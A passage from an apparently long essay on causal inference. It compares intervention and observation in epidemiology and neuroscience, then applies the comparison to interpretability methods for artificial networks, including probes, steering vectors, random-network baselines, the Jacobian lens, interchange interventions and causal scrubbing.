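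Snow didn't know how water transmitted the disease, but the imagined experiment would not have revealed that either, so this gap doesn't mean he found only a correlation. His evidence was also a fairly severe test. If bad air caused the disease, as the leading rival theory held, neighbours who breathed the same air should have been at equal risk whatever they drank.

However, Snow's comparison works only if the households with clean and contaminated water were otherwise alike. He had to find evidence of this, whereas assigning the water to households at random would have made them alike on average, even in ways that nobody had thought of.

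### Two meanings of "intervention"

Mikhalevich defines an intervention as a deliberate, targeted perturbation that someone makes to learn about a system. By this definition, Snow did not intervene. Woodward doesn't mention people in his conditions for a clean intervention, and he says explicitly that any process with the right causal characteristics qualifies, so the two definitions classify several cases differently.

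| Change | Deliberate act by a researcher? | Meets Woodward's conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Switching on a strong light at random to drive certain cells | Yes | Yes, if the light affects the outcome only through those cells |
| Switching on the light whenever the animal looks alert | Yes | No |
| A water company supplying some houses and not others | No | Roughly, if the households are otherwise alike |
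| A stroke | No | Rarely |

Mikhalevich considers the reply that nature or society intervened on Snow's behalf, and answers that an intervention without an agent would be just a causal influence. But under Woodward's definition it would be more than that, because most causal influences don't meet his conditions for an intervention. An animal's alertness, for example, influences its neurons but doesn't count as an intervention on them, because it also affects the animal's choices by other routes.

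Much of the dispute therefore depends on how "intervention" is defined. If an intervention has to be deliberate, Snow's work is a counterexample to the claim that causal theories can be tested only by intervention. But it is an example of such a test if any change that meets Woodward's conditions counts as an intervention. The case for intervention needs only Woodward's definition, because the difference between P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) doesn't depend on who or what sets X.

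### Whether experiments give better evidence

The philosopher Samir Okasha defended experiment in 2011 with an argument from probability. Suppose a researcher is 50% confident in the law that every cell with a certain gene falls silent during sleep, and thinks that if the law is false, half of the cells with the gene fall silent. The researcher inserts the gene into a cell and checks the cell during sleep. If the cell is silent, the researcher's confidence rises to 67%, because silence has probability 1 if the law is true and 0.5 if it is false.

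Now suppose the researcher merely comes across a cell that has the gene and falls silent. Suppose also that 10% of cells would have the gene if the law is true, and 20% if it is false. The probability of finding such a cell is then 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 if the law is true and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if it is false, so the researcher's confidence in the law stays at 50%.

Mikhalevich replies that the researcher only has to know that the cell has the gene before checking it, so picking out a cell that already has the gene would work as well as inserting the gene. Okasha accepts that such "organized observation" can work, but calls it a rudimentary experiment. Boyd and Matthiessen, in *Observations, Experiments, and Arguments for Epistemic Superiority in Scientific Methodology*, respond that all the scientific methods of gathering data they know of are organized in this sense.

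This reply succeeds against Okasha's argument, but laws of the form "every F is G" are not causal claims. If cells with this gene usually carry a second gene, the second may be what silences them. Knowing in advance that a cell has the first gene doesn't help to tell which gene is responsible, but inserting the first gene into randomly chosen cells does, because it breaks the usual link between the two genes.

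Adrian Currie and Arnon Levy gave a different defence in 2019, arguing that experimenters can isolate an object, change only the property of interest, and repeat the procedure many times with fine variations. Boyd and Matthiessen agree that these things are valuable but deny that they require physical manipulation. They judge a method by how many rival hypotheses researchers can reliably tell apart using its results. That depends on factors such as how clear the signal is, how well researchers understand the sources of contamination, and how widely conditions vary. Natural conditions are sometimes better than a laboratory's on these measures. Cosmic rays, for instance, arrive faster than people could readily produce them.

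Boyd and Matthiessen acknowledge that the case for random assignment is strongest where researchers know least about the possible confounders. Astronomers can sometimes compensate for the lack of random assignment by choosing comparison galaxies that match those they are studying in the relevant ways. This is much harder for a neuroscientist who records a few hundred cells out of millions, because most of the possible confounders are unrecorded and nobody has a complete list of them.

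Mikhalevich suggests that the advantages of intervention are mostly practical, such as not having to wait for an event to happen. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth watched baboons in Botswana for years and concluded that the animals keep track of one another's rank. They then played recordings in which a high-ranking baboon seemed to submit to a lower-ranking one, and listeners looked towards the sound for longer than when the calls matched the animals' ranks. Mikhalevich argues that enough natural reversals of rank would have given equally strong evidence. But a real reversal might follow a fight or an injury, which could itself attract attention. The recordings excluded those events, so their advantage was not only practical.

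Waiting may not help at all if one thing never occurs naturally without the other. In the original example of an animal choosing left or right, the cells copy the hidden signal U exactly. The rival theories differ in what they predict when the cells are active while U is off, but even a researcher who could record U would never see that happen without intervening.

Intervention also has a disadvantage that observation can avoid. Boge (2024), in *Re-Assessing the Experiment / Observation-Divide*, points out that control can disturb what a researcher wants to study. In a study at the Hawthorne factory, researchers gradually dimmed the lights, but productivity fell only when the light was about as weak as moonlight. Later analysis suggested that the attention the workers received had raised their motivation enough to compensate. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they hold an animal's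 head still. Boge concludes that researchers should value observation as a complement to experiment because it is not prone to the same errors.

Intervening on a variable can hide what normally causes it. Boyd and Matthiessen cite formal examples from Spirtes and colleagues in which observation can distinguish two causal structures but intervening on one variable cannot, because setting that variable removes its dependence on a hidden common cause. If two theories disagree about what normally drives a cell, forcing that cell to fire will not show which is right. The experimenter would have to intervene on the supposed drivers instead, or record enough other variables to work out the answer.

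### Injuries as natural experiments

Strokes and head wounds damage parts of people's brains without any researcher choosing where. Researchers can compare hundreds of patients to see which damaged areas are associated with a particular symptom. Among US veterans with penetrating head wounds, for example, those with damage to the amygdala, an area involved in fear, had a lower risk of post-traumatic stress disorder.

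The path of a bullet through the brain is close to random, but a stroke follows the blood supply, and areas fed by the same artery tend to die together. Suppose areas P and Q share an artery, and only damage to P causes loss of speech. If 95% of strokes that damage Q also damage P, 95% of patients with damage to Q will lose their speech. Q will look essential for speech unless researchers examine the few patients whose strokes damaged Q but spared P. Studying more patients helps only by adding to that small group.

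Studies of injuries have other confounders too. Researchers seldom have measurements from before the injury, so they cannot always tell whether a patient already had the symptom. Damage can also disrupt distant areas, as it did in the finches that lost Nif. When injuries in different places cause the same symptom, researchers sometimes find that all the damaged places connect to one hub. This is evidence that the network as a whole is involved, but it does not show that the hub produces the symptom, because the hub may be intact in every patient.

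Imprecise treatment can provide similar evidence. Clinicians often aim magnetic stimulation for depression by measuring from landmarks on the scalp, so it reaches slightly different parts of the frontal cortex in different patients. Sites further forward and further to the side have worked better. Although the stimulation is deliberate, these differences in location are accidental. They may not be random, though, because they may depend on the shape of a patient's head, which could vary with age or sex.

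### Borrowing methods from economics

Economists can rarely run experiments on an economy, so they have developed ways to find causes in existing data. *Quasi-experimental causality in neuroscience and behavioural research* (Marinescu, Lawlor and Kording, 2018) describes how neuroscientists and psychologists could adapt these methods. *Quantifying causality in data science with quasi-experiments* (Liu, Ungar and Kording, 2021) defines a quasi-experiment as a method that exploits random or nearly random variation in existing data. The more common approach is to measure the likely confounders and adjust for them. But Liu and colleagues point out that nobody can test whether the unmeasured variables are also confounders, so the result is only as credible as the assumption that they are not.

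One quasi-experimental method uses thresholds. Students who just pass a scholarship exam are much like those who just fail it, so a later difference between the two groups is probably due to the scholarship. A research proposal listed on Grantome aims to use the same idea in neuroscience. Noise may determine whether a neuron's voltage just reaches the firing threshold or just misses it. Suppose a second neuron fires 20% of the time after the first just reaches the threshold and 12% of the time after it just misses. A hidden cell that excites both neurons would have been about equally active in the two cases, so it can't easily explain the difference. The first neuron's spike seems to raise the second's chance of firing by 8 percentage points. The method requires recording the first neuron's voltage as well as its spikes, and the result applies only to moments near the threshold.

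Another method uses an *instrumental variable*, which changes the supposed cause, affects the outcome only through that cause, and shares no causes with the outcome. *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* (Lepperød, Stöber et al., 2023) proposes using a neuron's refractory period, the brief time after a spike when it cannot fire again, as the instrumental variable.

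A wide beam of light is too broad an intervention to isolate one neuron's effect, because it makes many neurons fire at once. Suppose it excites neurons A and B, and only B drives a third neuron, C. Whenever the light comes on, A and B tend to fire and C tends to follow, so A seems to drive C. The light cannot serve as an instrumental variable for A's effect on C, because it also affects C through B.

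But sometimes A happens to have fired just before the light came on. A is then refractory and misses the pulse, while B and the other neurons still respond. If A drives C, C should respond less often to these pulses. Let Z be 1 if A fired in the 2 milliseconds before the pulse and 0 if it did not. Let X be 1 if A fires in response to the pulse, and Y be 1 if C fires just afterwards. The estimated effect of a spike in A on C is

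[P(Y=1 | Z=0) − P(Y=1 | Z=1)] / [P(X=1 | Z=0) − P(X=1 | Z=1)].

Suppose that when A is ready, it responds to 60% of pulses and C fires after 30% of pulses, and that when A is refractory, it responds to none and C fires after 24%. The difference in C's firing divided by the difference in A's is 0.06/0.60 = 0.10, so the estimate is that a spike in A raises the chance that C fires by 10 percentage points. The raw difference of 6 points is too small because A ignores 40% of pulses even when it is ready.

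The method assumes that whether A fired just before the pulse is random. This is only roughly true, because A is more likely to have fired when the whole network is active, and C is more active then too. Suppose A has no effect on C, but C fires after 30% of pulses when A is ready and after 34% when A is refractory. The estimate is −0.04/0.60, or about −0.07, as if A inhibited C.

Lepperød and colleagues correct for this by subtracting C's firing in the time window before its response. If that earlier firing was 5% when A was ready and 9% when A was refractory, C's firing rises by 25 points in both cases and the false effect disappears. Economists call this *difference in differences*. The full formula makes a similar correction for A's own firing. The method works only if C's firing would have risen by the same amount in both cases without any effect from A.

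In a simulation of these three neurons, ordinary regression and a standard correlation method both wrongly indicated that A drove C. The refractory method alone gave a slightly negative effect of A on C. With the correction, it gave almost no effect and correctly showed that B drove C. In larger simulated networks, it generally made smaller errors than the other methods, though its errors grew as shared excitatory input became stronger.

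So far the evidence for the method comes only from simulations, and the method needs about a million pulses to reach its full accuracy. At the simulated average of one pulse every 50 milliseconds, that would take about 14 hours. Lepperød and colleagues recommend the method only for smaller or sparser networks or for experiments that stimulate few neurons, not for densely stimulated mammalian cortex. The method also estimates A's total effect on C, including any effect through other neurons.

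The method still requires intervention, because it uses light to make neurons fire. But the experimenter doesn't have to control A separately. A is less likely to fire in response to the light during its refractory periods, so natural variation in A's firing provides the comparison.

### Predicting stimulation from a resting brain

In *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity*, Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues (2024) asked whether recordings of undisturbed activity could predict what an intervention would do. They recorded through 96 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys sitting awake in the dark, in seven sessions with each monkey. From these recordings they estimated how strongly the neurons near each electrode influenced the neurons near every other electrode.

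*Convergent cross-mapping* works backwards from effects to causes. If x drives y, y's history contains traces of x, so a researcher should be able to reconstruct x from y's history. If y has no influence on x, reconstructing y from x's history should work less well.

Nejatbakhsh and colleagues then stimulated single electrodes with a weak current for 120 milliseconds and compared activity in the 200 milliseconds before and after. They ignored the stimulation period because the current can interfere with the recording. On average, stimulation had larger effects at the electrodes where the resting data had indicated a significant influence. Nearby electrodes tended to have both stronger estimated influences and larger effects, but the relationship remained after the researchers removed the effect of distance.

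This is a success for passive observation, since many unrecorded cells could have spoiled the result. The method also coped with moderate amounts of shared input in simulations. But several other methods, including Granger causality, used the same resting recordings and did not consistently predict which electrodes the stimulation would affect in the two monkeys. Granger causality had done fairly well in a simulated network, but that did not guarantee it would work in a brain, so stimulation was needed to find out which method to trust.

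Since convergent cross-mapping passed this check, it could help researchers choose stimulation sites from similar recordings, which would spare animals and patients some trial and error. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues leave open whether influences estimated at rest would predict the effects of stimulation during a task, when the area may receive different inputs.

### What can cause an effect and what does

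Observation can also supply something that interventions can't. The essay *When Observation Beats Experiment* describes researchers who suspect that a chemical, X, makes a strain of laboratory rats purple. Reducing X in the purple rats removes the colour, and making ordinary rats produce more X turns their coats purple. The results seem to prove that the strain is purple because of X.

But suppose the colour also depends on a second chemical, Y, and a coat turns purple when X + Y is more than 8. Ordinary rats have 3 units of each, 6 in total. Purple rats have 3 units of X and 6 of Y, 9 in total. Reducing X to 1 in the purple rats lowers the total to 7 and removes the colour. Raising X to 6 in the ordinary rats brings the total to 9 and turns them purple. Both experiments succeed even though the two strains have the same amount of X. Researchers have to measure X and Y in unaltered rats to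 discover that Y is responsible for the difference.

Research on ageing motivated the essay. Scientists in that field often look for substances that speed up ageing when added and slow it when removed. Such a substance can affect ageing, but it may not change much as an animal ages.

The same distinction applies to neurons. Suppose each extra spike per second in a group of cells changes some measure of behaviour, Y, by b, and the cells' firing rate, X, varies independently of Y's other causes. The cells then account for

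b² × Var(X)

of the natural variance in Y. Stimulation can measure b, but it takes a recording of undisturbed activity to measure Var(X). If the firing rate is the same on every trial, the cells can't explain why the animal goes left on one trial and right on the next, however strongly stimulating them affects its choices. The evidence about area MT is convincing partly because Newsome and colleagues both stimulated the cells and recorded their natural firing.

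Observation still cannot replace experiment. In the rat example, measuring X and Y would explain little unless earlier experiments had shown that both affect the colour.

### What a test needs

The argument's third premise mentions only interventions, but Snow and the refractory method suggest a broader version: to separate causal theories that predict the same passive data, researchers need variation in the supposed cause that is independent of the confounders. They can impose that variation, find it in nature, or rely on assumptions that guarantee it. The method that identifies causes from non-Gaussian noise, for example, assumes that each variable has its own independent noise. Researchers need none of this to separate theories that predict *different* passive data.

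Experimenters who impose the variation can secure that independence with a coin toss, though they still have to check that the light or current affected only its target. Researchers who rely on natural variation have to argue for independence case by case, as Snow did for London's water. Assumptions are the least secure basis for a causal conclusion when nothing outside the recordings supports them.

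## Reading information from an artificial network and changing it

Researchers can read every activation in an artificial network, so if passive data still cannot distinguish two theories, missing recordings are not the reason. A neuroscientist whose recordings fit several theories, by contrast, can hope that recording more cells would show which one is right.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) treats a network and the inputs one wants to explain as a structural causal model. The program supplies the functions and the inputs are the background factors, so researchers know the causal graph among the units from the start, but they don't know how the units carry out a task. *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* (Millière and Buckner) notes that one could write out a large language model (a network trained to predict the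 next word of a text) as a single enormous formula, which would be useless for explaining its behaviour in a particular context. The unsettled theories are about things larger than units, for example that a model uses the sentiment of a film review to reach a verdict on it.

Suppose units A and B both equal +1 when a review is favourable and −1 when it is not, but the network's verdict depends only on B. Recordings from a million reviews would show that A and B predict the verdict equally well. Setting A to −1 on a favourable review leaves the verdict unchanged, while setting B to −1 reverses it. (In a network this small, one could also see from the weights that A leads nowhere. In a large network, A's influence may pass through thousands of later units, and the practical way to add up all the routes is to change A and run the program.)

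### What a probe measures

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. To build one for sentiment, a researcher runs the network on labelled reviews and stores the activations a₁, a₂, … of one layer. The probe then calculates

p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for favourable reviews and low for the others. The network itself stays the same. If the probe also does well on new reviews, the layer carries information about sentiment in a form that this kind of classifier can read.

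*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that probing research flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of the information present in activations. Millière and Buckner, however, compare a successful probe to a device that uses the ripples in a pond to identify a word thrown in as block letters. The ripples carry information about the word, but the pond doesn't represent it. On the philosophical account Millière and Buckner adopt, an activation pattern represents a property only if it carries information about that property, influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can be wrong. A standard probe provides evidence only for the first condition.

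Evidence from probes needs a control, because a flexible probe can learn a task by itself. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recount how Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced *control tasks*, in which the probe has to predict random labels with no linguistic content. Probes could score highly on these too. If every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, a probe that can identify each word can memorise its tag. A score of 97% on real parts of speech therefore means much less if the same probe scores 92% on random tags.

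Elazar and colleagues (2021) went further with *amnesic probing*, which removes the information a probe relies on and checks how the model then performs. Joshi and colleagues report that how well a probe could extract a property did not correlate with how much it mattered to the task, so removing an easily decoded property could have little effect. In the example of units A and B, a probe reads sentiment perfectly from A, but erasing it there changes nothing.

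More recent work tests probes more strictly before anyone changes the network's activations. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) studies models that control robots from images and instructions, and distinguishes three standards a property can meet. A property is weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on new examples of the same kind. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still works after the experimenter alters the inputs that determine the property. For example, a probe for a robot's progress through a task might actually track elapsed time, which the experimenter could detect by putting the object back at its starting point halfway through. Neither kind of decodability shows that the model uses the signal. To establish that, experimenters must show that the property is also *steerable*, meaning that changing the activations produces the actions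 the model would take if the input had really changed. This standard is demanding because the behaviour must change in the right way.

### Sentiment at three levels

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers say which level of Pearl's hierarchy a claim about a network belongs to and match their evidence to that level. The table applies their scheme to film reviews. The 92% comes from their hypothetical example.

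| Level | What the researcher does | What the result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Trains a probe on layer 12 that is right for 92% of new reviews | Sentiment is decodable from layer 12 | Whether the network uses it |
| Intervention | Sets the sentiment signal in layer 12 to "unfavourable" and gets more unfavourable verdicts | This change affects verdicts on the kinds of review tested | Whether other routes matter, and whether the effect holds for other texts |
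| Counterfactual | Asks whether one particular review would have received a different verdict with a different signal | An answer for that review | The answer for any other review |

For interventions, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define the effect of a component V on some measure m of the output as

m(normal run) − m(run with do(V = v′)).

If the model gives "favourable" a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.3 after the change, the effect is 0.6. The new value v′ can come from another input, or it can be an average, zero or noise. Mueller and colleagues warn that different components will appear important depending on this choice, so a claim about a component's effect is incomplete unless it states which kind of value was used.

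An average effect doesn't show what happens to any one text. Suppose the verdict is favourable when a + b is above zero, where a is the sentiment signal in layer 12 and b is the total contribution from all other routes. One review has a = 2 and b = −1, and another has a = 2 and b = 5. Setting a to −2 in both changes the totals to −3 and 3, so only the first verdict changes.

Joshi and colleagues argue that replacing activations does not by itself answer counterfactual questions, because these require a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. This seems too strict when the question is about exact numbers. The only background factors are the text and any random numbers the program used, and a researcher who has both can rerun the same case with one activation changed. The objection does apply when the question is about sentiment. Suppose that 4 of the 5 units of b in the second review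 also come from its favourable tone, along a route that bypasses layer 12. Reversing the tone everywhere in the network gives −2 − 4 + 1 = −5, an unfavourable verdict, but reversing it only in layer 12 leaves the verdict favourable. What the verdict would have been "if the network had registered the review as unfavourable" therefore depends on which activations the researcher counts as registering it.

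Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often researchers claim more than their evidence supports. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports. In a typical case, researchers intervened on some components and described this as finding "the circuit" for a behaviour. About 12% of claims skipped a whole level, as when researchers train a probe and conclude that a model "encodes" something, though many researchers use "encodes" informally to mean "is decodable from". These figures are rough. A language model made the main annotations, agreement among the seven models that repeated the work was moderate, and more lenient coding lowered the 53.5% figure to 47%.

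### When reading and steering disagree

Researchers usually test a decoded property by steering. They collect pairs of prompts that differ in the property, average the differences between their activations to get a vector v, and add a multiple of v to the activations while the model processes new text. Steering can fail even where a probe does well, because a probe needs only a direction that predicts the property. In the network with units A and B, a probe can put all its weight on A and be right every time, but steering along the probe's direction would then have no effect on the verdict.

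*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found this pattern in language models. It split activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation pattern as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Changing the features that mattered only to the probe altered the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. Changing a smaller set of features that mattered to both the probe and the model consistently altered both the reading and the behaviour.

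*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied language models answering medical questions and found almost no correlation between a probe's confidence about a case and how well steering worked on it (r = −0.002). One likely reason is that 88% of the signal used for steering was shared with computation the model needed for the task. Erasing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The probe could still help decide when the model should decline to answer, because that requires only prediction.

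Steering can also fail because one vector is too simple. If the difference between paired prompts is (1, 0) for half the pairs and (0, 1) for the rest, the average, (0.5, 0.5), matches neither. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis, tested steering on 36 datasets about assistants' behaviour and personality. Vectors worked more reliably when the differences for individual pairs lined up with the average. The thesis concludes that behaviours often correspond to curved or otherwise nonlinear patterns, which adding a fixed vector can't reproduce.

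A failure to steer is therefore weak evidence, and sometimes no evidence, that a model doesn't use a property. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studies models that mention candidate answers while writing out their reasoning. In a preliminary check, steering was applied at the point where the model gives its answer, where it should have had an effect if the method worked. It changed none of 400 answers, so the paper treats its steering results as uninterpretable. Swapping in the model's whole internal state from just before it mentioned a different candidate did change which candidate it mentioned next. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of these cases, against 0.3% without a swap. But the study set no threshold in advance for treating an effect as zero, so this comparison doesn't show that the swapped state has no influence on the final answer. According to the paper,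 the swap was also almost bound to change the next mention, since the full state must contain whatever the later layers need to produce it.

Researchers can also steer a model to an answer that they cannot read from its activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared steering with reading in 72 combinations of task and model. In ten, the researchers could steer the model to the answer but not read it, and in three they could read it but not steer. When one model had to name a country's capital, steering produced the right answer 88% of the time, but the answer was among the ten most likely words in the readout only 5.6% of the time. However, the readout was the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. A trained probe might have found answers that the logit lens missed.

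Successful steering does not prove that a model represents a property either. In *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), researchers searched for vectors that would make a language model produce a chosen sequence of tokens (words and word fragments). They succeeded almost perfectly, even with random sequences of up to 28 tokens. It is implausible that the model already had a representation of each random sequence. A vector that can be adjusted freely enough can force an output by a route that the model never uses on its own, much as strong stimulation can move an animal's leg through cells that do not normally move it.

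*Representation Without Control* (2026) argues for this reason that reading and steering together make a stricter test than either alone. Some properties pass this test, including the language of a model's output. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that some of the directions along which activations vary most separate English from Chinese or Spanish. Pushing activations along these directions switched the output language in two small models, and control tests indicated that the push had not simply disrupted the model. The middle layers were resistant to the change, while the late layers were sensitive to it. Pushing too far made the text incoherent.

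### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotions the people felt. The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates neural activity from changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels. A standard analysis at the time found voxels in the salmon whose signal significantly predicted the emotional situations.

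The mistake was testing many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 voxels and a threshold of one in 1,000, about ten will pass by chance. Dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of voxels lowers it to five in a million, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%.

Méloux and colleagues argue that research on artificial networks also produces false findings like the apparent brain activity in the dead salmon. They replaced all the trained weights of BERT, a well-known language model, with random ones and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main patterns in its activations correlated with the sentiment of the sentences, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Their new experiments cover only correlations and probes, but they also cite work by others in which sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits gave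 plausible explanations of random networks. Causal methods can have the same problem. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, in general, existing methods for matching a network to a simpler causal model can succeed on random networks.

Unlike the salmon, which had no information about the photographs, a random network carries information about its input, because random weights still turn "wonderful" and "terrible" into different activations. The probe's success can therefore be real. It would still be false to conclude that *training* taught the network to represent sentiment, and correcting for the number of tests would not prevent this mistake.

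The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with many copies that have random weights. If a researcher applies the same method to B random copies, then

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

Méloux and colleagues compared each layer of trained BERT with 20 random copies. Every trained layer predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better. In another language model, probes for the locations of places did better than random copies in the final layers.

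The negative results are tentative because the comparison used only 20 random copies. A trained network that outscores all 20 gets p = 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold. If even one copy does as well, p rises to about 0.095 and the layer's result is not significant. The trained network's lead over the random copies on sentiment did grow in later layers, so a comparison with more copies might have detected a difference.

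Random copies make a probing study a stricter test, because they show what the probe would have found if training had contributed nothing to the network. But they don't test whether the network uses what the probe finds. Méloux and colleagues themselves call passing the random-copy test "a very low bar". They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated margin of uncertainty. They also want researchers to specify in advance which causal questions the explanation should answer, what forms it may take and how they will measure its errors. If several incompatible explanations do equally well, the stated uncertainty should reflect that.

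### From reading to intervention in one study

Research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how the two steps can work together. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, summarised in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), introduces the Jacobian lens, a way to read activations. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in the activations would alter the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. For example, if raising an activation by 0.01 raises a number in the final layer by 0.03, the rate is 3. They averaged these rates over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. To read an activation pattern h, they multiply it by J and apply the model's final output step, which gives a ranked list of words that the pattern tends to make the model produce, now or later.

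When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. Explanations of random networks can also look convincing, so the researchers intervened to test whether these words reflected the model's thoughts. One method swaps the amounts of two words' vectors in an activation pattern and leaves the rest of the pattern unchanged. Another suppresses everything the lens picks out. After suppression, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it did worse at more complex reasoning that it had not written out. A result like this is most informative when removing an equal amount of other activity does less harm, since any damage usually affects difficult tasks first.

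The Jacobian lens uses matrices that measure the effects of small changes, so it is not a purely passive method. This is an advantage over a probe, which can identify a unit like A that has no effect. But averaging the effects of small changes over 1,000 prompts doesn't show what a large change will do in one context. The researchers also call the lens approximate and incomplete, partly because it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

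Their most demanding test checked a new prediction of the theory. If a model's silent reasoning relies on representations of what it might say later, then training it to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect should also improve its behaviour when nobody interrupts. The researchers trained a model this way, and its behaviour without interruptions measurably improved. After training, the lens showed words such as "honest" and "integrity" in those uninterrupted contexts. Removing these representations largely undid the improvement, which would be surprising if the training had worked through some unrelated mechanism.

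## Testing a whole explanation of an artificial network

The experiments on sentiment and silent reasoning tested claims about single signals. A complete explanation of how a network performs a task lists the steps of the calculation, identifies which activations carry the result of each step, and implies that the other activations don't matter. Researchers can test all of these claims together, but several wrong explanations can pass the same test.

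### Swapping values between two runs

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the formal theory behind the most common approach. An explanation is a simple algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing one of its steps has the same effect as changing the network's corresponding activations. Researchers check this with interchange interventions, which replace an internal value computed on one input with the value computed on another.

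An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks that the network adds the first two numbers, holds their sum, S, in a particular group of units, L, and then adds the third number. For the input [1, 3, 5], this algorithm gives S = 4 and an output of 9. For [4, 5, 6], it gives S = 9 and an output of 15. If the value of S from the second run replaces the value of S in the first, the algorithm's output becomes 9 + 5 = 14.

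The researcher then does the same to the network, copying L's activations from the run on [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5]. This swap can test the explanation because rival theories about L predict different outputs after it. On ordinary inputs they predict the same output, since the total is the same whichever numbers the network adds first.

| What L holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
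| The sum of the first two numbers | 14 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 12 |
| The first number only | 12 |
| The total | 15 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 |

One swap can't always distinguish between rival explanations. Two of them predict 12, but their predictions would differ if L's activations came from [2, 9, 7] instead. The output would then be 17 if L held the sum of the last two numbers and 10 if it held only the first. Researchers therefore make many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can be right on every ordinary input and still have imperfect interchange intervention accuracy.

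Real networks often spread a value like S over many units. To find it, researchers train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which represent S. They swap the values of those coordinates between runs and convert the result back into activations. The map is usually linear, which amounts to rotating the axes.

### Causal scrubbing

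Researchers usually use an interchange intervention to check that a swap changes the output in the predicted way. An explanation also implies that many other swaps should not change the output, and Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests as many of those as possible at once.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and determines whether at least one of the first two is above 3. According to a proposed explanation, unit A checks whether the first number is above 3, unit B does the same for the second, and unit D combines the two results. In this explanation, the third number is irrelevant, and so is unit C, although it also feeds D.

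1. Pick an input at random, such as (5, 0, 7). The right answer is yes.
2. Pick another input for which D should have the same value, such as (1, 9, 2). According to the explanation, D's activation on this input should do just as well.
3. Build that activation from swapped parts too. For (1, 9, 2), A's result should be no and B's should be yes. So take A's activation from an input whose first number is 3 or less, such as (2, 8, 6), and B's from an input whose second number is above 3, such as (7, 4, 1).
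4. Take C's activation from any input at all. Do the same with the numbers that supposedly don't matter to A or B.
5. Let the network calculate D and its output from these parts, and record the error.

The network is now working with fragments of several unrelated inputs. If the explanation is right, it should still answer yes. After many rounds, the researchers calculate

share of performance recovered = (E_random − E_scrubbed) / (E_random − E_normal),

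where E is the average error and E_random is the error when the correct answers are shuffled. If the error is normally 0.1, rises to 0.3 with scrubbing and would be 1.1 with shuffled answers, the explanation recovers 0.8/1.0 = 80% of the performance.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small network that judges whether the parentheses in a string are balanced. In their explanation, the answer comes from three components: two check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks that no closing parenthesis comes before its partner. Specifying how the first two worked recovered 88% of the performance, and specifying only the third recovered 84%. Specifying all three recovered 72%, so the explanation was roughly right but missed something.

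The researchers also tested a popular explanation of how a small language model continues repeated text, for example by predicting "Smith" after "Mary" because "Mary Smith" appeared earlier. The explanation recovered only 35% of the model's performance, but a revised version that let information travel by more routes recovered 86%.

These scores mean little unless we know how specific the explanation is. The explanation that the network somehow turns its input into its output allows no harmful swaps, so it scores 100%. An explanation with more routes rules out more harmful swaps, so some of the rise from 35% to 86% was to be expected.

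Redwood Research acknowledges that a false explanation can pass the test. If two features always occur together in the data, the method can't show which of them a unit detects. An incomplete explanation can also look better than it should. Suppose one component adds 5 to the score for the right answer and a second, which counteracts the first, subtracts 2. If the explanation leaves out the second component, scrubbing replaces its output with a value from a random input, which will often be 0. The right answer then gets 5 instead of 3, so the scrubbed network seems to perform at least as well as the original. Redwood proposes letting a critic make the explanation more specific in whatever way changes the score most.

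In a later comment, one of the method's inventors wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led the group to give up interpretability research. The inventor also doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network that is not a toy. Another researcher replied that explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic had held up quite well under scrubbing. Both statements can be true, because the inventor's doubt did not extend to toy networks. The low scores also count in the test's favour, because they show that it can give results its own inventors did not want.

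### Many explanations that pass

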